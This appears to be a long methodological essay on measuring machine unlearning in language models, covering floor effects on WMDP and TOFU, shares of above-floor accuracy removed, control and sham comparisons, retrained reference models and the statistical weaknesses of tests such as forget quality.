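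A score can also end near chance because the researchers aimed for that result. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make unlearning harder to reverse, using 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions from WMDP. They stopped each unlearning run when the model's prediction error on ordinary Wikipedia text passed a threshold. They set this threshold separately for each method so that forget-set accuracy would approach 25% while MMLU accuracy stayed reasonable.

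Llama-3.1-8B started at 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, and all 16 combinations of methods lowered its score to between 20.2% and 31.7%. Because of the stopping rule, any method strong enough to reach the target is likely to end with a score in this range. The size of the drop therefore depends mostly on the base model's starting score, and a final score near 25% is little help in comparing methods. After the researchers retrained each model on part of the forget set, the models scored between 28.5% and 57.7% on the held-out part.

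Xiao and colleagues' main result was how much accuracy came back after retraining, not the score near chance. That recovery is fairer to compare when the methods start from similar scores. Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with its closest competitor at saved points where the two scores were almost equal, and less accuracy still came back with theirs.

Their main outcome, accuracy after retraining, may have its own selection effect, because they also used it to choose a setting for their method. They tried seven values and report five for biology, with accuracy ranging from 24.2% to 36.7%. The value used in their main results gave 26.4%, so they didn't just choose the one with the lowest score. They also scored each question by the probability of the right option, which reduces noise. But holding out a fifth of the questions leaves only about 41 on cybersecurity and 29 on biology.

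As with choosing questions, the remedy is to use one set of questions to pick the settings and stopping point, then score the chosen model once on another set. Unlearning should still target the knowledge that both sets test. Otherwise, a high score on the second set may only show that the forget set didn't cover the knowledge it tests. Small benchmarks are hard to divide. Splitting 144 questions in half leaves 72 for the final score, and guessing alone would give that score a standard error of about five percentage points.

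## What happens to the drop when scores are near the floor?

A larger test reduces random error, but it doesn't give a weak model's score more room to fall. On a four-option test, a model that scores 40% can lose only about 15 points by forgetting, because guessing scores about 25%. This is a floor effect, in which scores bunch together at the bottom of the scale and the test can't distinguish between people or models that differ in what they know.

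If a model scores near the floor before unlearning, its score has little room to drop, so even thorough forgetting can look slight. A score that reaches the floor after unlearning also doesn't show whether any knowledge remains.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives an example in which two methods, RMU and negative preference optimization, both changed a model's answer to a question from B, which was right, to D. A multiple-choice test would score them the same, although the two unlearned models behaved differently when they wrote out their answers. Across 12 methods, the paper also checked how far the written answers still implied the correct ones. One group of methods left almost nothing, RMU left an intermediate amount, and a method called ELM left much more. (The methods that left least can also damage a model's writing in general.)

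### Equal forgetting, unequal drops

Suppose that two models each forget half of what they know, and guess blindly whenever they don't know an answer:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known before | 60% | 20% |
| Accuracy before | 70% | 40% |
| Answers known after | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy after | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Drop | 22.5 points | 7.5 points |

The stronger model's drop is three times as large, although both models lost the same share of their knowledge. If the models redraw all their guesses, detecting the drop with 80% power takes about 60 questions for the stronger model and about 520 for the weaker one.

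The same arithmetic can make a targeted method look untargeted. Researchers often compare the drop on the forget questions with the drop on control questions about other subjects. Suppose the base model scores 40% on the forget questions and 70% on the easier control questions. A method that removes half of the target knowledge and a fifth of the control knowledge lowers the forget score by 7.5 points and the control score by 9, so it seems to have damaged the control knowledge more. If the forget questions are the easier ones, a method that damages everything equally can look targeted. Choosing control questions on which the base model scores about the same as on the forget questions avoids both errors.

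Some researchers check that scores have enough room to fall before they test any removal method. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, and required a gap of at least 15 points between a model trained on the forget set and one trained without it. MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people, had a gap of only 13 points with their training recipe, so they left it out of their main study. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) criticizes MLLMU-Bench and another benchmark on similar grounds, arguing that nobody can reliably assess whether facts were removed from a model that never properly learned them. A fixed threshold is only a rough guide, though, because a 13-point gap that is plenty on a test with thousands of questions is very little on one with 40.

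### The effective floor

The floor in these examples is the chance level, 25%. The effective floor is often higher. It is the accuracy of a model that lacks the target knowledge but has every other skill that helps on the test.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, estimated it for the WMDP cybersecurity questions using human ratings of 128 questions. Twenty of these turned out not to test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which of several options is used to compress files. An unlearned model should still be able to answer these 20 questions.

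Their base model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the test as a whole. If it kept scoring 58% on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its accuracy would be:

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 0.30

Easley and Farquhar consider this a cautious estimate, because the harmless questions tend to be basic and the model is more likely to get them right. If the model answered all 20 harmless questions correctly and guessed on the other 108, the floor would be (108 × 0.25 + 20) / 128, or 37%.

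The paper's own method, LIRA, trains a model to represent a harmful request much as it represents a harmless one. It lowered Gemma's score from 58% to 37%. With a floor of 25%, that drop removed 64% of the accuracy above the floor. With a floor of 30% it removed 75%, and with a floor of 37% it removed all of it. The exact match with the 37% floor is weak evidence of complete forgetting, because training was set to stop once accuracy fell below 38%.

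RMU lowered the same model's score further, by 24.0 points to about 34%. If the true floor is 30%, some of the target knowledge may have survived. If the floor is 37%, RMU must have damaged harmless knowledge too, which makes its lower score the worse result.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 20 harmless questions in a sample of 128, the share in the whole test could plausibly be from 10% to 23%. Combined with the uncertainty about how many of the harmless questions the model can answer, this puts the floor between about 28% and 42%. This range assumes that a model without the dangerous knowledge scores exactly 25% on the dangerous questions, and shortcut questions would raise the floor further. As *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out, badly written wrong options can raise or lower accuracy, so even complete unlearning may not bring accuracy to the chance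 level.

TOFU has a more extreme version of this problem. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B scored well above 63% on its multiple-choice questions without any training on the invented authors. One question asks how an author uses her Chilean background in her novels. It has six options, and the five wrong ones all say she writes about some other culture and describe this as a mistake. The researchers removed all such questions before running their tests.

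### Scores below chance

A score well below chance is often a warning sign, even though it may look like especially thorough forgetting. One possible cause is that the model can still identify the right answer but has learned to avoid it, which can happen when it is trained against the recorded answers.

Suppose the model that knew 20% of the answers now rejects the right option whenever it recognises it, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. The usual correction for guessing would put its knowledge at −7%. But if the model ranks each recognised answer last, an evaluator who always picks its last-ranked option would score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%, the same as the base model. This check needs no extra runs, because the evaluator already has the probabilities of all four letters.

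A few cases in the retraining experiments by Xiao and colleagues suggest that knowledge may be easy to recover even when the score after unlearning is low. Among four variants of one method, the one with the lowest biology score after unlearning, 16.6%, had the highest score after retraining, 35.4%. On cybersecurity, three variants rose from about 20% to about 37%, while one rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%. But another biology variant rose only from 21.4% to 24.3%, so a low score doesn't always mean that the knowledge is easy to recover. The held-out sets were also very small.

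A broken answer format can also lower the score. When a program searches the model's written answer for a letter, a model that no longer gives one will score close to zero. The usual WMDP rule prevents this, but it is still sensitive to details such as whether the evaluator adds up the probabilities of equivalent tokens like "a" and "A". Easley and Farquhar found many cases where adding them changed the top answer. An unlearned model may also choose the same letter every time, so that its score is the share of questions for which that letter is right. Counting how often the model picks each letter would reveal this.

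A model can also score below chance because it doesn't know the answer and the wrong options are more plausible than the right one. In one of Khan and colleagues' experiments, a model trained without the forget questions answered only 6% correctly once the options were reordered, while the unlearned models answered 25%. The unlearned models scored about four times as high as a model that had never been trained on the questions, even though 25% is chance on a four-option test and would look like complete forgetting.

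Pushing the score as low as possible is therefore a poor goal. Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned models with models trained without the forget set. Among the unlearned models that still scored at least 70% on the retain set, a lower forget score usually meant a closer match in overall performance. Among the rest, which unlearning had badly damaged, methods with lower forget scores produced worse matches.

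### The share of above-floor accuracy removed

An obvious way to correct for a weak baseline is to divide the drop by the room available:

share removed = (before − after) / (before − floor)

This gives 22.5/45 for the stronger model in the example and 7.5/15 for the weaker one, or 50% for both. If the floor is the chance level, the result is the share of its knowledge that the model lost, corrected for guessing.

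Correcting for the floor can reverse which of two drops looks larger. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell by 32.5 points on WMDP biology, the target, and by 26.5 points on MMLU's virology section, which covers knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Measured from a floor of 25%, the method removed 84% of the available accuracy on WMDP biology and 97% on virology.

Physics teachers have long used a similar measure, the normalized gain, which divides the improvement in a class's average score by the largest improvement possible:

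normalized gain = (after − before) / (100 − before)

In *Correcting the Normalized Gain for Guessing*, Stewart and Stewart (2010) tested whether guessing distorts the normalized gain. Students took a test of electricity and magnetism with five options per question before and after a course. They marked each answer "I'm sure" or "I'm guessing", and the scoring rules penalized them for wrongly claiming to be sure. Giving no credit for answers marked as guesses lowered the average score from 29.7% to 9.0% before the course and from 65.9% to 56.7% after it, but the normalized gain was 0.52 either way.

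A simple correction for guessing keeps 100% fixed and stretches the scale downward from there. The improvement and the room for improvement grow by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The share removed also stays the same, but only if researchers have estimated the floor correctly. They don't have to estimate the top of the scale, because a perfect score is always 100%. The table shows how much the estimate of the floor matters.

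| Assumed floor | Share removed, 70% → 47.5% | Share removed, 40% → 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 56% | 75% |
| 32.5% | 60% | 100% |

For the weaker model, an error of a few points in the floor can turn half forgotten into completely forgotten.

### Averaging shares across topics

A researcher might calculate the share removed for each topic on a test and then average the results. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, analysed the equivalent method for students, which averages their individual gains. They showed that measurement error biases this average, however many students take part. Calculating the gain from the class averages avoids this bias in a large class. Measurement error also creates a false correlation between students' initial scores and their gains.

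The same thing happens with the share removed. Suppose two topics both have a true accuracy of 40% before unlearning and 32.5% after, but through luck the base model scores 45% on one and 35% on the other. The shares are then 12.5/20 and 2.5/10, or 62.5% and 25%. Their average is about 44% instead of 50%, and the method seems to work better on the topic with the higher measured baseline. Averaging the scores first gives the correct share, 7.5/15, or 50%. A topic with a measured baseline of exactly 25% would have an undefined share because the formula would divide by zero.

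Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, studied 4,409 students in a university mechanics course over nine years. Semesters with better-prepared students also had higher normalized gains, and earlier research had found a positive correlation of 0.33 between initial scores and gains. Measurement error can't explain these positive relationships, because the false correlation that Navarrete and colleagues derived is negative.

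The share removed could also depend on the baseline for real reasons. A model with a high baseline may have seen more of the facts many times in training, which makes them harder to remove. So two methods that remove equal shares from different base models aren't necessarily equally strong.

Christman and colleagues also describe a proposal to replace normalized gain with Cohen's d, which divides the change by the standard deviation of the scores. Its supporters argued that this reduces floor effects. It wouldn't help in the running example, because both models have a pooled standard deviation of about 0.48 across questions. Their d values are 0.47 and 0.16, still a ratio of about three to one.

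### When the baseline is barely above the floor

Even with a known floor, the share removed becomes unstable when the baseline is low, because random error in the baseline affects both the drop and the number that divides it. To calculate a 95% interval, try every possible share R and work out:

drop − R × (before − floor)

If R is the true share, this should be close to zero. The interval contains every R for which the result is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The statistician Edgar Fieller devised this method. The table applies it to three models that each lose half of their knowledge, on a test the size of WMDP biology (1,273 questions), with a floor of exactly 25% and all guesses redrawn.

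| Accuracy before → after | Share removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 70% → 47.5% | 50% | 44% to 56% |
| 40% → 32.5% | 50% | 31% to 67% |
| 30% → 27.5% | 50% | −27% to 99% |

The last result is compatible with both almost complete forgetting and no forgetting. On a test of this size, the interval for the share has no finite limits if the baseline is less than about 2.5 points above the floor. With 144 questions, this happens if the baseline is below about 33%. In such cases, it is better to report the drop with its own interval and omit the share.

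Dividing by the baseline without subtracting the floor avoids the instability but brings back the original problem. Krishnan and colleagues report some results as a fraction of the initial score, which is reasonable for questions that need a written answer, because lucky guesses are rare. On a multiple-choice test, however, the two models in the running example would keep 68% and 81% of their initial scores despite having forgotten equally.

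The best scale also depends on the purpose of the test. The share of knowledge removed is useful for judging how strongly a method worked, but a developer worried about misuse cares more about how much is left. After both models lose half of their knowledge, the stronger one still knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the weaker one knows 10%.

### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong

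*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for WMDP accuracy that counts only the top-ranked option, so the score can miss large changes in the probability of the right option. Near the floor, a wrong answer scores the same whether that probability is 24% or 1%.

Finer measures use the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. Xiao and colleagues averaged the probability of the right option across questions because this responds to partial changes in knowledge. Two other measures are cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and those of a perfect answer. Easley and Farquhar could calculate both for their multiple-choice tests but reported accuracy because it is easier to interpret.

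Averaging the probability a model gives to the correct answer can also remove much of the noise from lucky guesses. A model without the relevant knowledge that gives each option 25% will score exactly 25% on any set of questions. But if it puts nearly all of its probability on one randomly chosen letter, the average is about as noisy as accuracy.

These measures mix knowledge with confidence, which is their main weakness. A language model gives each option a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. If the right option's raw score is 2 higher than each of the other three, its probability is e²/(e² + 3), or 71%. If unlearning halves all the gaps between raw scores, the probability falls to e/(e + 3), or 48%. The model still ranks the options in the same order, but its average probability on such questions has dropped by almost 24 points. One remedy is to rescale the unlearned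 model's confidence to match the base model's on unrelated questions before comparing the two models.

The measure also determines which changes count most. A fall in the right option's probability from 90% to 25% raises cross-entropy by 1.3, while a fall from 2% to 0.02% raises it by 4.6. Cross-entropy therefore gives more weight to making an unlikely answer even less likely than to losing an answer the model knew well.

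The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods. When Easley and Farquhar applied GradDiff to Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell by 1.1 points, but cross-entropy on written answers rose by 35.5. RMU lowered accuracy by 24.0 points and raised cross-entropy by only 1.7. GradDiff trains the model to increase cross-entropy on the forget set, so we should expect a large rise even if the model can still pick out the right answer.

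## What should the unlearned model be compared with?

Comparing an unlearned model only with its base model shows that its answers changed, but not why. Researchers in other fields call this a one-group before-and-after design and treat it as weak evidence. If a clinic gives all its patients the same drug and their fevers fall, the drug may have worked, or the fevers may have fallen on their own.

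A drop in accuracy can likewise reflect lost knowledge, general damage or a change in how the model guesses. Four further comparisons, listed from weakest to strongest, help distinguish these causes.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Null run: repeat the test on a model that should not have changed | Noise and faults in the measurement | One more test |
| Control questions about other knowledge | General damage | A set of suitable questions |
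| Sham unlearning: the same procedure aimed at unrelated content | Side effects of the procedure on the forget questions | One more unlearning run |
| Reference model trained without the forget set | A wrong idea of how an ignorant model scores | One more training run |

### Null runs

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how further training changes a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to comply with harmful requests. The method starts with a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model. The difference should be close to zero.

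Repeating the WMDP test on the same model reveals little, because the usual scoring rule gives the same answers every time. A more useful null run puts the base model through the whole pipeline, including the unlearning code, with the size of the updates set to zero. Any change in the score then comes from something other than unlearning, such as a different prompt template or a loss of numerical precision when the software saved the model.

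Kaplan also tests the instrument on changes of known size, by varying the share of harmful advice in the training data. Unlearning researchers could do the same with invented facts, by teaching copies of a model all, half or none of them and checking that the test recovers those shares.

### Subtracting the drop on control questions

Control questions test knowledge that unlearning should leave alone. If the model gets worse at these too, part of the drop on the forget questions is probably general damage. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts that part:

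targeted drop = (forget before − forget after) − (control before − control after)

The table applies it to four published results, with WMDP biology as the forget questions and MMLU as the control.

| Model and method | Drop on WMDP biology | Drop on MMLU | Targeted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU (Li and colleagues) | 32.5 | 1.0 | 31.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU (Wang and colleagues) | 23.6 | 18.4 | 5.2 |
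| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent (Wang and colleagues) | 39.8 | 36.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, refusal rules (Pan and Wang) | 50.7 | 1.4 | 49.3 |

Gradient ascent has the largest raw drop of the three Zephyr-7B runs but the smallest targeted drop. The two RMU runs differ by 9 points in their raw drops and by 26 points after the control is subtracted. The refusal rules have the highest figure, even though they didn't change the model's parameters. The estimate can be used to distinguish targeted effects from general ones, but not removed knowledge from hidden knowledge.

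Because the forget and control sets contain different questions, their sampling errors are independent and their variances add:

standard error = √(SE_forget² + SE_control²)

Each term on the right is the paired standard error of one drop. For a model that starts at 40% and redraws all its guesses, the drop on 1,273 questions has a standard error of 1.5 points. Subtracting the drop on an equally large control set raises this to 2.2 points, and with 300 control questions it would be 3.5. Detecting a targeted drop of 5 points with 80% power takes about 1,880 questions in each set, compared with 940 for a raw drop. These standard errors account only for variation from the choice of questions and the guesses, not for how much the result would differ in another unlearning run.

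### Choosing the control questions

The estimate depends on the assumptions that, without any targeting, the procedure would have lowered both scores by the same number of points, and that answering the control questions doesn't require the target knowledge.

The first assumption is doubtful when the control is all of MMLU, because damage to a model's knowledge of biology may hardly affect subjects such as law or history. In Li and colleagues' RMU run, accuracy on MMLU's virology section fell by 26.5 points, so using only that section as the control leaves a targeted drop of only 6.0 points. That drop isn't statistically significant, because the section has 166 questions and the standard error is therefore between 3.7 and 5.5 points, depending on how many answers changed.

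But virology may be too close to the removed knowledge to serve as a control. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biological knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. A good control covers a neighbouring topic that unlearning could also damage, but that doesn't depend on the facts being removed.

The base model should also score about the same on both sets, since a higher score can fall further. The sets should contain similar shortcuts too. In WMDP biology, for example, the longest option is often right. If unlearning only stopped a model from favouring long options, its score would fall further there than on control questions whose options are equally long, and the difference would inflate the estimate of forgetting.

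A drop on the control questions isn't always damage. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that if training on the forget set gave a model some wider ability, the unlearned model should lose that ability too, because a model trained without the set would lack it. Their example is a model that improved at mathematics by training on unauthorised worked solutions. The model would keep that improvement even if it refused to repeat the solutions.

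### The targeted forgetting effect

Kim and colleagues apply the same subtraction to a model's prediction error, or loss. Their targeted forgetting effect is the rise in loss on the facts in the request minus the rise in loss on the retain set. For a single small step of gradient ascent, they show that:

targeted forgetting effect ≈ η(‖g_F‖² − g_F · g_R)

Here g_F and g_R are the gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets. Each points in the direction in which a small parameter change raises that set's loss fastest. Gradient ascent on the forget set moves the parameters by ηg_F, where η is the step size. A small move changes the loss on any set by roughly the dot product of the move and that set's gradient, so the forget loss changes by about η‖g_F‖² and the retain loss by about η(g_F · g_R). If the two gradients are identical, the step harms both sets equally and the effect is zero.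 If they are at right angles, the step harms only the forget set.

The experiment with invented authors suits this method unusually well because the model had learned the requested facts and the retain set equally thoroughly. After 60 steps, its average probability for the correct answer had fallen by 0.683 on the requested facts and by 0.337 on the retain set. Subtracting the second drop from the first leaves a targeted drop of 0.346, so about half of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

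Damage made up a larger share of the fall as training went on. After 24 steps, the probability on the requested facts had fallen by 0.345, of which 0.238, or 69%, was targeted. Between steps 36 and 60, it fell by another 0.130, while the probability on the retain set fell by 0.091, so most of the extra fall was damage.

Scores on other facts about the same authors, which the model knew but the request left out, fell by 0.372. That is only 0.035 more than the drop on the retain set, so the forgetting had hardly spread to those facts. A before-and-after test without the retain set for comparison would have suggested that it had.

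Adding never-learned facts to the request shrank the targeted part from 0.346 to 0.120, because of the extra damage to the retain set.

### Sham unlearning

Control questions can't show what the procedure does to the forget questions themselves. A sham run can. Researchers take a fresh copy of the base model, apply the same unlearning procedure to unrelated content, and then ask the forget questions. Since both copies start from the same score, the baseline cancels:

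targeted drop = accuracy after sham unlearning − accuracy after real unlearning

Both models answer the same questions, with the same shortcuts and the same floor, so a paired comparison such as McNemar's test applies directly.

A sham run could explain the odd result in which GradDiff raised Phi-1.5's cybersecurity score from 33.4% to 40.0%. If GradDiff aimed at cookery texts also raised the score to 40.0%, the rise would have nothing to do with cybersecurity, and there would be no sign of targeted forgetting. If the sham run raised the score to 44%, the real run would have removed about four points of accuracy, a loss that the before-and-after comparison does not show.

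The sham run has to change the model about as much as the real one. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends matching the number of steps and gradient calculations, and the total running time, when testing whether a component of an unlearning method causes forgetting. The model should also know the sham content about as well as it knows the forget set. Otherwise, the extra damage from unlearning unfamiliar content could make the targeted drop look too small.

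Sham runs appear to be rare in unlearning research, but Kaplan's study of behaviour includes a close equivalent. It trained two models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared them with copies trained only on correct advice. Harmful advice changed behaviour far more than correct advice did. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of the correct-advice copy even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on the reasoning setting, so a reasoning model needs to be tested with reasoning both on and off.

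### Reference models

Null runs, control questions and sham runs all help to isolate the effect of unlearning, but none shows what score an ignorant model would get. A model trained without the forget set does. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for attempts to match such a model:

distance(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ τ

The tolerance τ and the measure of distance can vary, but the unlearned model is always compared with the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues argue that without this comparison, a lower score mainly reflects control over the model's output on one set of prompts. By their definition, WMDP tests whether a capability is suppressed rather than unlearned. TOFU includes a reference model, but Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers using the benchmark left it out and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting.

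O'Brien and colleagues trained models that can serve as a reference when the knowledge to be unlearned is hazardous biology. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. For the most strictly filtered model, they excluded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as "viral assembly". This filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. They also trained an otherwise similar model on the unfiltered text.

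| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Robust multiple choice (868 questions) | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Cloze (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% |

(Another set of results in the same paper gives 43.2% and 34.7% on the robust questions.)

The filtered model scores at chance on the cloze test, which doesn't show the other options. On the robust multiple-choice questions it scores ten points above chance, more than six standard errors. Much of that excess probably comes from comparing the options, since a model can still answer many of the robust questions from the options alone. Some may come from general biology, or from a few facts that the filter missed. The effective floor for this model is about 35% on the robust multiple-choice questions and about 25% on the cloze test.

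Using 25% as the floor for both tests would be misleading. The filtered model would seem to lack only 42% of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy on the robust multiple-choice questions, but all of it on the cloze test. An unlearning method that exactly reproduced the filtered model's lack of knowledge would therefore look like a failure on the multiple-choice questions.

A score below the filtered model's can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, to the unfiltered model. Its multiple-choice score fell below the filtered model's, while its cloze score stayed slightly above. This split suggests that circuit breaking changed how the model answers and didn't simply remove its knowledge, though O'Brien and colleagues count the lower multiple-choice score as better protection.

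Filtering might also have lowered the score by removing examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and a less strictly filtered one further on 98,764 documents of such questions. Both scores rose by about two points, and the gap between them went from 9.7 points to 9.8. Lack of practice with the format therefore doesn't explain the difference.

These models are a reference for ignorance of a broad subject, because the filter removed far more than the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They are also a direct reference only for the unfiltered model from the same project. An unlearning researcher can apply a method to that model and compare the result with the filtered ones, all of which are public. (The filtered models also resist further training on the removed subject much better than unlearned ones.)

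### Retrained models also differ from one another

A single reference model is an imperfect target because retraining with another seed or batch size would give a slightly different model. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of stricter and looser filters, and the resulting models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the robust questions. If these are treated as four draws from one population, a fifth model could plausibly score from about 31% to 39%.

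The order of training also affects the difference score. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* trained copies of several language models on the same four datasets, placing the one to be forgotten first, second, third or last, and then ran identical unlearning on every copy. With gradient ascent on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the log probability of the responses to be forgotten fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last.

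They also proved that in a simplified linear model, the gap between two such copies grows exponentially with the number of gradient-ascent steps, so the two copies can't both stay close to the same retrained model. The result applies only to methods that use the forget set alone, not to methods such as RMU and GradDiff, which also train on retain data.

In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (January 2026), Ribero, Schrab and Gretton showed how this variation can make a statistical test unreliable. They trained a small image classifier and applied unlearning methods to make it forget ten randomly chosen images. They then used a two-sample test to check whether the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models came from the same distribution. The test detected a difference for every unlearning method, but also for models properly retrained with half as many steps or a different batch size.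 Allowing any set of outputs to be about 10% more likely under one model than the other didn't solve the problem.

Their alternative is a three-sample test, which adds the original model. It starts from the assumption that unlearning worked, in the sense that:

distance(unlearned, retrained) ≤ distance(unlearned, original)

The test rejects this assumption only if the unlearned model is clearly closer to the original. The table shows how often each test reported a failure.

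| Model under test | Two-sample test with 10% allowance | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, half as many steps | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, different batch size | 40% | 0% |
| Further training (fine-tuning) | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 0% | 0% |

The two-sample test rejected the properly retrained models more often than it rejected models unlearned by pruning or dampening. The three-sample test passed both retrained models and rejected three of the four unlearning methods. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of these methods, so the table provides little evidence about which is best. The results also don't show how the test would perform on a language model.

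The three-sample test is also easy to pass. Suppose distance were measured only by accuracy on the robust biology questions. With the original model at 43.0% and the reference at 35.4%, any unlearned model below 39.2% would pass, including one whose accuracy had fallen just over halfway to the reference and one too damaged to answer anything. Ribero and colleagues would ideally test whether the unlearned model matches any of the models that valid retraining could produce, but they say a practical way to do this is still an open problem.

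A simple approach is to train several reference models and report the spread of their scores beside the unlearned model's score. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* found that retrained image classifiers usually varied less across random seeds than unlearned ones did, so a few reference models may be enough to show a large difference between them and the unlearned model.

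### If retraining is too expensive

Unlearning exists to avoid retraining, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* that needing a retrained model to check the result defeats the purpose. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 high-end chips to train each of their models, and their compute contract came to $476,000. Today's leading models are far larger, so retraining one would cost more.

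Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to verify. They don't ask every paper to retrain a leading model, but they want researchers either to justify a substitute or to make a weaker claim, for example that the model no longer discloses the information. They suggest three substitutes:

- repeating only the stage of training that introduced the forget set
- running the whole comparison on a smaller model
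- using a saved copy of the model from before it saw the forget set

Developers can also use a reference model to validate a method once, before they apply it many times. With invented facts, a small reference model takes about ten minutes to train, so a laboratory could train ten in an afternoon.

Such results may not carry over well to large models. Invented facts are usually the last thing a model learns, and in the experiments on training order, material learned last was often the slowest to unlearn. Models learn hazardous knowledge from the web throughout the main stage of training, often from many documents. A method could work well on one kind of knowledge and badly on the other, so a small-scale reference is only indirect evidence for a claim about a large model.

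Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference model. They split the forget data in half and measure the statistical dependence between the model's outputs on the two halves, which tends to be higher for data the model trained on. They then check whether this dependence is closer to that of data known to be in the training set or data known to be outside it. On image classifiers, the method's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to poor, and was lowest on small sets of images. For hazardous knowledge from the web, the method would also need comparable text that the model had certainly never seen, which would be hard to find.

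Some developers may not want their unlearned model to match a retrained one. If a dangerous fact also appears in the retain set, a model retrained without the forget set will still learn it. Yoon and colleagues would consider an unlearned model correct if it still answered a question about that fact, while a developer trying to prevent misuse would consider it a failure. For that developer, the retrained model shows how much accuracy is possible without training on the forget set, but the developer still has to decide how much hazardous knowledge is acceptable.

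## How can a test show that no knowledge is left?

A significant drop in accuracy shows that a model answers fewer questions correctly than before. The claim that no knowledge is left needs different evidence. Researchers often cite a final score that isn't significantly above chance, but any model will pass that check if the test is small enough.

A significance test assumes that the model is guessing and rejects that assumption only if the score is too high to be luck. On 40 four-option questions, a blind guesser gets 10 right on average, and a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects guessing only at 16 or more. A model that knows 10% of the answers would score below 16 about 80% of the time, and one that knows 20% and has forgotten nothing would do so 44% of the time. With 1,273 questions, the same test would detect the knowledge in either model almost every time. A score consistent with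 guessing is therefore good evidence that no knowledge is left only if the test would probably have detected remaining knowledge.

### Forget quality in TOFU

Forget quality, which Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU, has this inherent weakness. For each question in the forget set, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded right answer. All probabilities are adjusted for length. A model that knows the answer has a low ratio. The evaluator then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of a reference model trained without the forget set.

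For any value x, the test takes the share of each model's ratios that are at or below x. The largest difference between the two shares, over all values of x, is the gap D. It is 0 if the two sets of ratios are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The p-value is the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ by at least D. With n questions, and when p is small, it is approximately:

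p ≈ 2 × exp(−nD²)

Forget quality is this p-value. A score above 0.05 counts as success because the test detected no significant difference between the unlearned model and the reference. But for any fixed gap between the two models, the p-value shrinks exponentially as questions are added, so a larger forget set makes the test harder to pass.

| TOFU forget set | Questions | Largest gap that still passes |
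|---|---|---|
| 2 authors | 40 | 0.30 |
| 10 authors | 200 | 0.135 |
| 20 authors | 400 | 0.095 |

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* proposes GUARD-IT, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged and steers its activations whenever a question resembles the forget set. The paper compares GUARD-IT with 15 versions of other methods on forget sets of 40 and 200 questions. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, all 16 had lower forget quality on the larger set, and on a one-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 16 did. The paper attributes the decline partly to the test's greater power on the larger set and partly to that set being harder to unlearn.

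One of its controls comes close to isolating the effect of sample size. Instead of steering the smaller model, the researchers added an instruction to refuse any question that resembled the forget set. Forget quality, which is a p-value, was 0.003 with 40 questions and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 200, a drop by a factor of 50 billion. Yet the gap between the model and the reference, calculated from these p-values, was almost unchanged, at 0.40 with 40 questions and 0.39 with 200.

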